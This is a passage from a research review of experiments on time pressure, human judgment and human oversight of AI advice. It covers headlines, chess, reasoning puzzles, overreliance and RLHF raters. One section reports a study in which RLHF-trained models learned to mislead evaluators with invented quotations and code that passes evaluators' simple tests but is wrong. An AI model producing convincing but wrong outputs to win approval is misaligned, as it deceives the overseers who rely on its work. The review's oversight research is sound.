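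People without a time limit judged 72.7% of headlines correctly, compared with 69.6% for people with one. Sultan and colleagues attributed the drop to lower sensitivity, which fell from 1.44 to 1.17. Both groups leaned towards calling headlines false, and the limit did not detectably change that lean, measured from the midpoint between the averages for true and false headlines. For a typical unfamiliar headline, their estimates imply that misses (false headlines judged true) rose from about 13% to 18%, and false alarms (true headlines judged false) from about 37% to 40%.

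The drop was only three points, but the limit was barely tighter than the pace people chose on their own. In a pilot with no limit, the median answer took 6.9 seconds. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what people could have done with ten minutes and a search engine.

Participants were more likely to believe headlines that favored their party, by about the same amount with and without the time limit. This is a little surprising because, in the drift-diffusion model, an initial bias toward one verdict matters more when people decide on less evidence.

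An earlier experiment, *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020), found a more uneven effect. It recruited 1,012 people online, and about 600 of them judged each of 16 political headlines twice. They first had seven seconds to answer while also remembering a pattern of five dots. They then saw the headline again and could take as long as they liked. The remaining participants judged each headline once, with no time limit.

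When people had more time, they believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. The odds of accepting a true headline, relative to a false one, grew by a factor of about 1.4. In a separate test with politically neutral headlines and 623 people, the factor was about 1.6. Extra time helped equally whether or not a headline suited the person's politics, which counts against the theory that people use extra thought mainly to defend their own side.

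Bago and colleagues did not separate sensitivity from criterion. Fewer misses with no more false alarms means that sensitivity rose, but their hurried participants also called headlines accurate more often overall. Sultan and colleagues found no such shift. The memory task in Bago and colleagues' experiment might explain the difference, because it took up attention as well as time.

People who see a headline twice may also guess that the experimenter expects them to change their minds. In *Does deliberation decrease belief in conspiracies?*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook raise this concern about earlier experiments on conspiracy theories.

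People can stick to a hasty judgment even when they have time to reconsider. On the neutral headlines, people who first answered in a hurry did worse on their second, unhurried answer than people who answered only once, with no time limit. On political headlines, this happened only when the headline went against the person's party. If reviewers behave the same way, a reviewer who gives a quick opinion and then has an afternoon to reconsider may do worse than one who has the afternoon without giving a quick opinion first.

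In *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment*, Shevchenko, Buchanan and Reips (2026) studied time limits over two weeks rather than in a single session. Three times a day, they sent fresh headlines to the phones of 110 students at a German university, replacing some with false versions written by an AI model. Some headlines, chosen at random, disappeared after seven seconds, but students could take as long as they liked to rate them. Students rated false headlines 0.22 points higher on a five-point accuracy scale when the headlines disappeared than when they stayed, while ratings of true headlines barely changed. The gap between ratings of true and false headlines shrank by about a quarter. Since students did not have to rush their ratings, the problem was probably that they could not finish reading the text or go back to it.

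### When more time stops helping

Extra time seems to help most when people have had very little. In *Matching Faces Against the Clock* (2016), 20 people did worse at matching faces when the target time was one second than when it was two or four. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people had to tell AI-generated images from real ones, with viewing times set at random. They recognised 77% of the AI images after five seconds, 80% after ten and 82% after twenty.

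Some images fooled people however long they looked. Viewers did worse than guessing on 43% of the AI images when they had one second, and on 17% when they had either 20 seconds or no limit. The images that fooled people even without a limit behave like the cases of misleading evidence in the drift-diffusion model.

The clearest failure to find a benefit from added time comes from reasoning puzzles. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research?*, gave 3,667 UK adults five puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 pence, but it costs 5. To get it right, people have to catch a flaw in their own first thought. Isler and Yilmaz assigned about 200 people to each of 18 conditions, including these:

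| Condition | Typical time per puzzle | Change in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | about 18 seconds | (baseline) |
| 5-second limit | 7 seconds | −0.46 |
| 10-second limit | 9 seconds | −0.38 |
| Forced to wait 10 seconds | 20 seconds | −0.01 |
| Forced to wait 20 seconds | 28 seconds | +0.02 |
| Had to write a reason for each answer | about 78 seconds | +0.19 |
| Longer training on common reasoning errors | about 25 seconds | +0.58 |

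People who had to wait 20 seconds spent about ten seconds longer on each puzzle than people with no limit, but did no better. Perhaps they had already settled on an answer and were waiting for the button to work. People with training spent less time per puzzle than those who had to wait, but they knew what kind of mistake to look for. For a company that wants better reviews, training reviewers in how outputs go wrong looks more promising than making them pause before they can click "approve".

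Isler and Yilmaz also tested the two-answer design on their puzzles. People's unhurried second answers were much better than their hurried first answers, but no better than answers from people who were never hurried. An improvement from the first answer to the second may therefore show only that people recovered from being hurried.

A time limit can hurt performance even when people have enough time. *Should Intelligence Tests Be Speeded or Unspeeded?* (2023) describes an experiment with Raven's matrices, a reasoning test in which people complete visual patterns. Most participants could finish comfortably within 20 minutes, yet scores were 0.35 standard deviations lower with a 20-minute limit than with no limit, and confidence was lower too. A deadline on a held review might reduce accuracy somewhat even if reviewers rarely reach it.

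### Forty-five seconds with a long article

A contract or a long AI-written report can take an hour to read, compared with seconds for a headline. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) tested people on stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. They built the test to measure how well AI models understand long texts, and researchers have since used its questions to study oversight.

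Each of the 6,737 questions has four possible answers, and five readers attempted each one under a time limit. They had unlimited time to study the question, then 40 seconds to skim or search the article and five more seconds to choose an answer. On other occasions, people from the same pool worked without a time limit and took 50 to 60 minutes to read a whole article and answer its 20 questions.

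Readers with a time limit got 48% of the questions right, compared with 25% expected from guessing. Readers without a limit agreed with the answer key 91% of the time, but their own votes had helped to set the key. Pang and colleagues therefore gave 367 of the questions to three new readers each, also without a limit. Their majority answer was right 93.5% of the time.

Half the questions form a "hard" subset, in which no more than two of a question's five hurried readers answered it correctly. The majority answer on this subset was still right 89% of the time. The gap between the hurried readers' low scores and that 89% exaggerates the effect of time pressure, because the questions were chosen for being ones that hurried readers got wrong.

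For example, if every question were equally difficult and a hurried reader had a 48% chance of answering each correctly, 54% of the questions would count as hard by luck alone, and the hurried readers would have averaged only 31% on them. A new group of hurried readers would average 48% on those same questions. Using the original readers' scores would therefore widen the gap by 17 points for reasons unrelated to time.

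Real questions vary in difficulty, so the true distortion is smaller. But the hard questions may not differ much from the easy ones. Unhurried readers thought that 26% of the hard questions required at least a third of the article, compared with 22% of the easy ones.

Even the full set of questions favours unhurried readers, because Pang and colleagues paid writers a bonus for questions that most hurried readers got wrong and most unhurried readers got right. They also discarded questions that unhurried readers found ambiguous. Hurried readers improved with practice, from 40% right in the first round to 58% in the last, probably because they got better at searching. Ordinary documents aren't designed to defeat skimming, although a deceptive one might be. The test also can't show whether hurry changes a reader's criterion for approval, because readers chose among four answers and didn't decide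 whether to approve or reject anything.

### Difficulty, skill and the chess clock

Chess lets researchers compare time with the difficulty of a decision and the player's skill. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) studied positions with at most six pieces, which computers have solved. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a winning position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss. To analyze time, they used online amateur games in which each player had three minutes for the whole game.

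The researchers then trained a program to predict blunders, using a sample in which half the moves were blunders. It was right 75% of the time when given only the difficulty of the position, 55% when given only the players' ratings and 53% when given only the time the player had left. Adding ratings and time to difficulty did not improve its accuracy. The main measure of difficulty was the share of available moves that were blunders. Among players of similar skill, those with about ten seconds left blundered less often than those who had over a minute left but faced positions where that share was 20 percentage points higher.

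For oversight, this suggests that making outputs easier to check could prevent more misses than giving reviewers a little more time. The study does not establish that time hardly matters, though, because every player was in a hurry and the blunder rate was nearly flat except in the last ten seconds or so. Most differences in time left therefore came with little difference in blunders. Time left on the clock is also different from time spent on a move. Players blundered more on moves that took longer, presumably because they slowed down when they were unsure. When Anderson and colleagues compared players in the same position, ratings alone predicted blunders 62% of the time and time left 54%.

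Even chess grandmasters play worse when they have much less time. In *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, Vidulich and Tsang (2026) compared the games of 20 grandmasters in two tournaments, one allowing an average of three minutes per move and the other 7.5 seconds. They matched the games so that each player faced the same opponents at both speeds. A chess program found a better move 20% of the time in the slow games and 27% of the time in the fast ones. The average size of the mistakes also rose, from about one pawn to one and a half. Taking frequency and size together, 18 of the 20 players did worse in the fast games.

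The result counts against the view that experts decide mainly by recognising familiar patterns and so lose little by hurrying. The two tournaments may have differed in other ways, though, such as how hard the players tried. Vidulich and Tsang also looked at world championship games. Moves made in under a minute usually weakened the players' positions less than slower moves did, except in the last five moves before a deadline. Champions seemed to know when they could safely move fast, but a deadline forced them to move fast even when it wasn't safe.

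### From short tasks to AI oversight

The experimenters chose at random who had to hurry, so the headline experiments give good evidence that hurrying itself makes people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

These experiments are weaker evidence about slow review. "No limit" often meant only a few seconds more than the limit, so they cannot show whether a day is better than an hour. They also didn't give people the equivalent of a log to open or a test to run, which is much of what an engineer gains from a hold. The reading test is closer to slow review because its hurried readers could not read most of the article. The large gap in its results, even after allowing for how the writers designed the questions, suggests that a reviewer first needs enough time to take in the material.

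Most participants were also online workers or students with no training in the task and little at stake. The results from grandmasters suggest that experts also judge less well when hurried, but chess players get far more practice and clearer feedback than most people who review AI outputs. Half of the headlines that Sultan and colleagues used were false, whereas someone who reviews an agent's actions may see one flawed action in a hundred and may come to expect the next one to be fine. Hurry could then shift the criterion as well as sensitivity, which an experiment with an even mix of true and false headlines does not test.

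## Experiments on AI advice under time limits

A reviewer who is short of time and can see an AI's recommendation can finish easily by agreeing with it. The experiments on headlines and chess did not offer this shortcut. Several research groups have studied how people use the shortcut under time limits, and most measured overreliance, meaning agreement with the AI when its recommendation was wrong or not the best available.

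### Sick aliens and a 60-second timer

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) asked online participants to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. Each puzzle gave an alien's symptoms and a set of logical rules for choosing a medicine. Some rules produced intermediate symptoms that fed into other rules, so participants had to work through several steps. The best medicine scored 1 point, a medicine that worked but treated fewer symptoms scored 0.5, and a wrong one scored 0.

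An AI recommended the best medicine for 60% of the aliens, a second-best one for 20% and a wrong one for 20%, which gave it an average score of 0.70. It also gave an intermediate symptom as its reason. Some participants saw this advice along with the puzzle. Others answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer. A third group got no advice, and a fourth got a random mix of the three arrangements.

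Under time pressure, participants saw a timer that counted down from 60 seconds for each alien. It turned orange at ten seconds and red at zero, then kept counting into negative numbers, but participants were never forced to answer. Those who had answered alone got another 20 seconds on the timer to reconsider. A second clock showed the time left in the session.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, with timers on in every other block. Among people who saw the advice first, overreliance was 0.51 without timers and 0.56 with them, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.13). The design may have hidden a larger effect, because people who started without timers sped up when the timers appeared and stayed fast after they were removed. Many of the answers given without timers therefore came from people who were already hurrying. Some of that speed probably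 came from practice. But if the habit carries over to real work, a team might keep rushing its reviews after a busy week ends.

The second experiment avoided this problem by giving each of 316 people a single 20-minute block, either with timers throughout or without them:

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per puzzle, no timer | Seconds per puzzle, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
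|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 | 0.51 | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 | 0.74 | 76 | 41 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 | 0.76 | 79 | 55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Random mix | 0.73 | 0.73 | 76 | 54 | 0.50 | 0.44 |

This time, overreliance rose significantly among people who saw the advice first (p = 0.008). With the timers on, they also overrelied more and were quicker than people who answered alone first. Without timers, neither difference was significant. Average scores did not differ significantly between the three kinds of assistance, with or without timers.

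Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points while the score fell by only three, partly because the AI gave the best advice on 60% of puzzles, so the extra overreliance affected only about 7% of all puzzles. A second-best medicine also still earned half a point. A person who spends 76 seconds on each alien gets through about 16 in 20 minutes, scores 12 points and accepts two or three of the AI's poorer recommendations. At 41 seconds each, they get through 29 aliens, score 22 points and accept about seven poorer recommendations. The faster pace might be worthwhile in a crowded emergency room, but it is a bad choice for a reviewer whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

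Hurried participants also had a good reason to rely on the AI, because people working alone under the timers scored 0.51, compared with the AI's 0.70.

Swaroop and colleagues counted an answer as overreliance whenever it matched a wrong or second-best AI recommendation. This may overstate overreliance, because a hurried person could easily choose a second-best medicine without the AI's advice.

### Whose answer comes first

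Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found what looks like the opposite effect. Participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks, first answering alone and then weighing an AI's suggestion, with a separate time limit for each stage. People who had longer to weigh the suggestion were more likely to follow it. The effect of the time limit for answering alone depended on the task. Overall, people tended to stick to their first answers.

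The two findings are compatible if hurry makes people more likely to choose whichever answer they have first. In the drift-diffusion model, a head start for one verdict matters more when people decide on less evidence. An AI recommendation that appears with the case gives the AI's verdict a head start, so hurry should increase agreement with the AI. When people have already answered, their own verdict has the head start, and they need time to change their minds. This explanation doesn't fit one result from the alien experiment, in which overreliance also rose a little under the timers among people who had answered first. This may be because they knew their hurried first answers were poor.

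A more relevant experiment tested professionals. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts, most with at least 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts did this first without help, then two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, half the images had a ten-second timer. These images blurred when three-quarters of the time had passed, but the experts could still submit an estimate after the timer ended.

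The researchers measured how far each expert moved from their first estimate towards the AI's, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means adopting the AI's figure. The average was 0.49 without the timer and 0.55 with it. The difference was statistically significant (one-tailed p = 0.005) but small. An expert who first estimated 40% and then saw an AI estimate of 60% would answer about 51% with the timer, instead of about 50% without it. The increase is not necessarily overreliance, because the AI was highly accurate on about half the images.

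When the experts' earlier estimates were wrong, they gave the AI's figure more weight if it was close to their estimate than if it was far from it. Rosbach and colleagues had expected time pressure to worsen this confirmation bias, but it looked slightly weaker under the timer. The researchers suggest that hurried experts rely on the AI whether or not it agrees with them.

Haduong and Smith (2025) got a less clear result in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. They asked 302 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right about half of the reviews. Participants normally earned a 50-cent bonus for each correct answer. In the timed condition they earned it only if they answered correctly within 30 seconds, and in another condition they also lost 80 cents for each wrong answer.

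The time limit made people less likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and less likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. Both effects were significant only among people who also saw explanations written by ChatGPT (p = 0.028 and 0.009 after correction for multiple tests). Haduong and Smith had asked ChatGPT to argue for whichever answer the AI had given, so it could make a plausible case for wrong answers as easily as right ones.

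Stressed participants seem to have become worse at telling good advice from bad, since they gave up right answers and also accepted less of the AI's good advice. Haduong and Smith conclude that these participants relied more on the AI. That would explain why they gave up right answers, but it would also have led them to accept more good advice.

Under the threat of losing money, people spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer considering the advice, but their accuracy barely changed. They were right only about 52% of the time before seeing any advice, so the reviews probably contained little evidence for them to find, however long they looked.

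### Anchoring and extra time

Anchoring is the influence of a first number or answer on later judgments. People start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but adjusting takes effort, and they tend to stop once they reach an answer that seems plausible. If this explanation is right, more time should help them move further from a bad recommendation.

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express this as a distortion of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief on new evidence. In their model, the person's odds between two answers are

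(odds from the facts)^α × (odds from the AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

An unbiased person has α, β and γ all equal to 1, while an anchored person has a β above 1. Suppose someone is predicting whether a student will pass a course, with even prior odds. The facts favour "fail" by 3 to 1, but the AI predicts "pass", and its track record justifies counting that as 2 to 1 evidence for "pass". An unbiased person ends up at 3 to 2 in favour of "fail". A person with a β of 2 counts the AI's prediction as 4 to 1 and ends up at 4 to 3 in favour of "pass", even though the facts are stronger evidence.

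Rastogi and colleagues tested how time affected 47 people making this kind of prediction for 36 students. They trained the participants on 15 examples and told them that the AI was 85% accurate. They reversed the AI's correct answers for eight students who were moderately hard to predict. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, depending on the block, and could not move on early.

People disagreed with the AI's reversed answers 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with its other answers about 10% of the time at every time limit, so the extra time did not simply make them more likely to disagree in general. But each participant saw only two reversed answers at each time limit, so each percentage is based on only 94 judgments. The 95% confidence interval for the trend is an increase of 1.5 to 27 percentage points over the extra 15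 seconds.

A larger experiment by Rastogi and colleagues had less encouraging results. Some of the 479 participants had 25 seconds per student when the AI had low confidence in its answer and 10 seconds when it had high confidence. Others had about 18 seconds for every student, or a random mix of 10 and 25. Everyone who worked with the AI averaged about 18 seconds per student. Accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group, including one that worked without the AI.

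The scheme was supposed to help most when the AI was unsure and wrong. People who had 25 seconds for these cases got 37.5% right, compared with 36.4% for those who had 18 seconds. Those who had 25 seconds and also saw a label saying that the AI's confidence was low got 43.8% right, a significant improvement. But people who had 25 seconds and no AI got 61.8% right. Extra time and the warning together recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the AI's bad advice, and the experiment cannot show how much of that gain was due to the warning alone.

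The short slots also backfired slightly, as people given ten seconds for high-confidence cases agreed with the AI 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the groups whose time did not depend on confidence. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that these people had begun to distrust the AI because they got long slots only for low-confidence cases.

Allocating time according to an AI's confidence also requires that its confidence track its accuracy. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) describes 24 trivia matches in which 23 expert players teamed up with 16 AI agents. When a player and an agent disagreed, the agent's reported confidence was little better than chance at predicting whether the agent was right.

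### Answering first and waiting

A designer can give people time before they see the AI's advice, instead of longer with it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three ways of doing this with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and picked a replacement with fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

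In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, some participants answered alone and then saw the AI's advice, some saw it only if they clicked a button, and some read "AI is processing the image" for 30 seconds before it appeared. The researchers took the idea of a wait from Park and colleagues (2019), whose work suggested that people judge more accurately when an algorithm is slow to answer. People may use the wait to form their own view and then check the AI's explanation against it.

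When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the ingredient it named 64% of the time. Across the three other designs, the figure was significantly lower, at 48% (p = 0.003). Those three designs did not differ significantly from one another. People using them chose the right ingredient in 27% of these cases, which was more than the 8% for people who saw the suggestion immediately but less than the 49% for people who had no AI.

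The wait in the meal experiment came before the advice, when people still had something to work out, unlike the forced wait in Isler and Yilmaz's puzzles, which had no effect. A company that wants a useful pause should therefore probably put it before the recommendation appears, rather than delaying the "approve" button afterward.

These designs did not improve performance overall. People chose the right ingredient for 57% of all meals, compared with 56% when they saw the advice immediately. Since they did better when the AI was wrong, they must have done worse when it was right. Their accuracy on those meals, calculated from the averages, fell from about 72% to 67%.

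The remedies can be compared by what they cost and what they prevent:

| Remedy | Extra time per 100 cases | Fewer bad suggestions followed, per 100 bad ones | Good suggestions lost, per 100 good ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering first, with timers on (Swaroop and colleagues) | 23 minutes | 15 | Not reported, but the overall score was no lower |
| 25 seconds instead of 10 (Rastogi and colleagues, first experiment) | 25 minutes | 19 | No visible change |
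| Answering first, clicking for advice or waiting (Buçinca and colleagues) | Up to 50 minutes for the wait | 16 | About 5 |

The benefits are surprisingly similar for such different tasks. Answering before seeing the advice seems to give the most benefit for the time it adds, though it helped little in the alien experiment when participants were not under time pressure. Those who answered first took only three seconds longer per puzzle than those who saw the advice first, and their overreliance was not significantly lower (0.36 versus 0.41). People who already have time may think the case through whether or not they see the advice first.

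People also differ in how much they gain from answering before they see the AI's advice. In the alien experiment, those who overrelied heavily on the AI in the first ten minutes tended to keep doing so in the next ten. An exploratory analysis split the participants under time pressure by how much they overrelied. The half who overrelied most scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the advice first and 70% when they answered first. The other half did about as well either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. An organisation could start all reviewers with the advice first and change the order only for those who accept too many planted errors.

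However, reviewers may resist the change. When the AI was wrong, participants in the meal experiment did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

Professionals who have already reached a diagnosis may also neglect AI advice, even when it is right. Swaroop and colleagues cite *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) for this concern. The study compared giving people advice before and after they made their own diagnosis in clinical imaging, and Swaroop and colleagues report that the order made no difference to the time people spent.

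Answering before seeing the AI's advice also affects how long people spend reviewing each case. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people spent about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first. This is an efficient use of time when the person and the AI make different mistakes, but mistakes they share get the least scrutiny. The pathologists' tendency to favour advice that resembled their own errors makes this worse.

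Showing people evidence can also slow them down. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people took about 41 seconds per estimate with either a recommendation alone or no help. When they saw evidence, with or without a recommendation, they took 52 to 57 seconds, which adds 18 to 27 minutes per 100 estimates.

### Why the results conflict

The experiments disagree partly because their timers worked differently. The timer in the alien experiment was only a suggestion, the one in the pathology experiment blurred the image, and the one in the hotel-review experiment took away a bonus. Rastogi and colleagues used time slots that also kept participants from finishing early, so the longest slot was partly an imposed wait. Only 15 of the 47 participants in their first experiment said they frequently used all the time they had.

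Participants also worked faster than the limits required. They averaged 41 seconds per alien against a 60-second timer when the advice came first, and about 20 seconds per hotel review with a limit of 30. An organisation that shows reviewers a generous countdown may therefore reduce their accuracy unintentionally. Removing the display, or showing it only near the end, might recover some of the loss at no cost.

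Skill matters too. The expert trivia players in *AI, Take the Wheel* worked in live competition, yet their overreliance was only 1.7%, and they missed only 3.9% of their opportunities to benefit from correct suggestions. The experiment did not compare time limits, so the pace may still have done harm. But someone who knows the answer can reject a bad suggestion almost immediately, while a novice has to work out the answer from the rules.

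The AI's error rate may matter most for applying these results elsewhere. Its advice was wrong or second-best for 40% of the aliens, and wrong for 50% of the hotel reviews and 25% of the meals. When errors are this common, a little extra suspicion does little harm, but many systems that people review at work are wrong far less often.

In the meal experiment, making people think first gained about 19 correct answers for every 100 wrong AI suggestions and lost about 5 for every 100 right ones. As a rough estimate, the gains and losses would balance if the AI were wrong about 21% of the time. If it were wrong 1% of the time, then among 10,000 suggestions people would correct 19 more mistakes but lose 495 right answers, or about 26 for each mistake corrected.

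Those numbers are uncertain, because the loss of 5 is estimated from rounded averages and people would probably trust a more accurate AI more. Still, they are some reason to use such a remedy selectively. Losing 26 right answers would not be worth it to catch a typo in a draft, but it would be to stop an agent from deleting a live database, especially if a wrongly rejected action can be tried again.

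## Judging outputs from models trained on human approval

In most of the experiments so far, nobody had shaped the AI's mistakes to get past a reviewer. But developers often train real language models on people's judgments of earlier outputs. If those people tend to miss a certain kind of flaw, training can make it more common, and the next reviewer then has a harder job to do in the same amount of time.

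### From verdicts to a training signal

The usual way to train a model on human approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, or compare two answers and pick the better one. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these judgments, and adjust the language model so that its outputs get high scores from the reward model. They use a reward model because asking a person about every output during training would be too slow and expensive, but it also reproduces the blind spots of the people whose judgments it was trained on.

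When people compare pairs of answers, the reward model usually gives each answer a score, r, chosen so that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Time pressure does the most damage when it pushes raters' mistakes in the same direction. Suppose answer A is correct but plain, and answer B is wrong but convincing. If careful raters pick A 70% of the time, A scores 0.85 higher and training favours correct answers. If half the raters are rushed and choose at random, A's share drops to 60% and its lead to 0.41, so training still favours correct answers, but less strongly. If rushed raters instead trust whatever sounds good, and A's share drops to 45%, B scores 0.20 higher and training favours wrong answers.

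Taking the majority verdict of several raters reduces random errors, but it cannot remove a mistake that most of them share. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), online workers checked about 25 sentences an hour written by Google's Gemini models. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict, from an average of 5.5 people, was right 80.6% of the time. Each majority verdict took about 13 minutes of labour.

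Some raters hurry. *Pander Score* (2026), which measures how far AI models defer to their users' opinions, had people check its automatic ratings. In one group, 71% of 1,883 ratings were made in less time than it takes to read the text at 250 words a minute. Those ratings were not training data, but a developer who buys ratings in bulk could easily get similar ones.

### More convincing, barely more correct

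In the best-known experiment on this problem, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models and measured how well people could judge their outputs before and after the training.

One task used reading questions from QuALITY, each cut down to two possible answers. The model chose an answer and argued for it. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, saw the argument and the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

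For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgments of arguments from an earlier study, and the other imitated users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two AI models. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for their problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot wrote only 2.4 tests per program on average, all simple. The rule's results correlated with people's verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

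| Source of the reward | Misses, before → after | All wrong verdicts, before → after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions: earlier judgments of arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 6.0 points |
| Questions: Chatbot Arena | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programs: two easy tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | 14.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three set-ups. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on questions with two possible answers, which is worse than random guessing. In drift-diffusion terms, training had turned slightly helpful evidence into misleading evidence.

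The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. The trained model invented or selected quotations that people found more convincing, and it was less likely to contradict itself halfway through an argument. Its programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied on simple tests they wrote themselves, which the programs tended to pass. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58.3% of the full set.

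### Did the time limit matter?

Evaluators spent at least as long reviewing the model's outputs after it was trained as before. They used all three minutes on the questions both times, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540). The extra misses therefore came from the change in the outputs. Wen and colleagues had no untimed group, so their experiment doesn't show whether more time would have prevented those misses.

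More time would probably have helped a lot with the reading questions. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 4,000 words. At 250 words a minute, an evaluator could read less than a fifth of a story in three minutes, and had to spend some of that time on the model's argument. Someone with half an hour could read the whole story and check the argument against it, and the unhurried readers in the study by Pang and colleagues got most such questions right. It is less clear that more time would have helped with the programs, because an evaluator with another ten minutes might just have written more simple tests, which the trained model's programs were good at passing.

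Haste is an even less convincing explanation for what the models learned. The people who had earlier judged arguments had no time limit and were told to do their best. Training on their judgments raised misses by 24.1 points, about the same as the 23.5 points from training on data from Chatbot Arena, where users may spend only about a minute on a comparison. The programming reward included no human judgments. None of the three training signals came from people working under the three-minute or ten-minute limits, so hurried rating cannot be the whole cause.

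When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true answers instead of human approval, correctness rose and misses rose much less. This fits the idea that models learn to mislead people when they are rewarded equally for being right and sounding right.

Part of the result has a more mundane explanation. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model received the story. The language model received only the story's opening during training, and in 86% to 88% of cases that opening did not contain enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and its best option was to sound convincing.

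When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, training raised its accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only the Chatbot Arena set-up and did not repeat the human study, so we don't know how often people would miss this model's mistakes. Missing text was a milder problem in the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions were too long for the model's input. A tight limit on output length may also have encouraged the dense code that evaluators found hard to read.

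The original researchers replied that they withheld the information deliberately, because people who evaluate AI outputs often have limited information too. This reply has some merit, since a rater with no time to open the story is in much the same position as a reward model that never receives it. But no model in this experiment was trained on hurried raters' verdicts, so their effect on a model remains a prediction. The results are therefore weak evidence about how much ordinary RLHF misleads people, and even weaker evidence about how much time pressure contributes.

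### Time without expertise

A reviewer with plenty of time can still lack the knowledge to judge an answer. GPQA, a test that Rein and colleagues published in 2023, has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that highly skilled people from other fields averaged over 30 minutes per question, with unrestricted web access, and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. People who had or were studying for a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% excluding questions where they later recognised their own mistakes.

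GPQA uses questions that experts wrote to defeat web searches, so it doesn't measure how often real reviews are this hard. It also doesn't compare reviewers given half an hour with reviewers given five minutes. Still, it shows that on some questions a clever outsider who searches for half an hour scores only nine points above chance, and a company that gives such a reviewer a longer hold may gain very little.

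Participants in GPQA answered the questions themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to review. They gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knew that it was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time", and then researched online for about 20 minutes before giving a verdict.

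GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions and the participants on 74%. After some 1,700 hours of research, assuming everyone kept to the 20 minutes, the group was no more accurate than someone who had agreed with GPT-4 every time. Research also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, so a long review can lead someone to approve a mistake with more confidence. One plausible reason is confirmation bias, since people who start out believing an answer may look for support and find it.

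### AI critiques as a way to save time

An AI system could point out flaws to reviewers who lack time or expertise. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of computer code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues describe training it with RLHF in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). This training could have produced a critic that only sounded critical, so they had contractors hide bugs in AI-written code, describe them, and then rate critiques of the code. Because the raters knew what the bugs were, they were less likely to be impressed by an eloquent critique that missed them.

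The researchers also asked contractors to write critiques themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. CriticGPT caught many more of the hidden bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments, despite the time they had.

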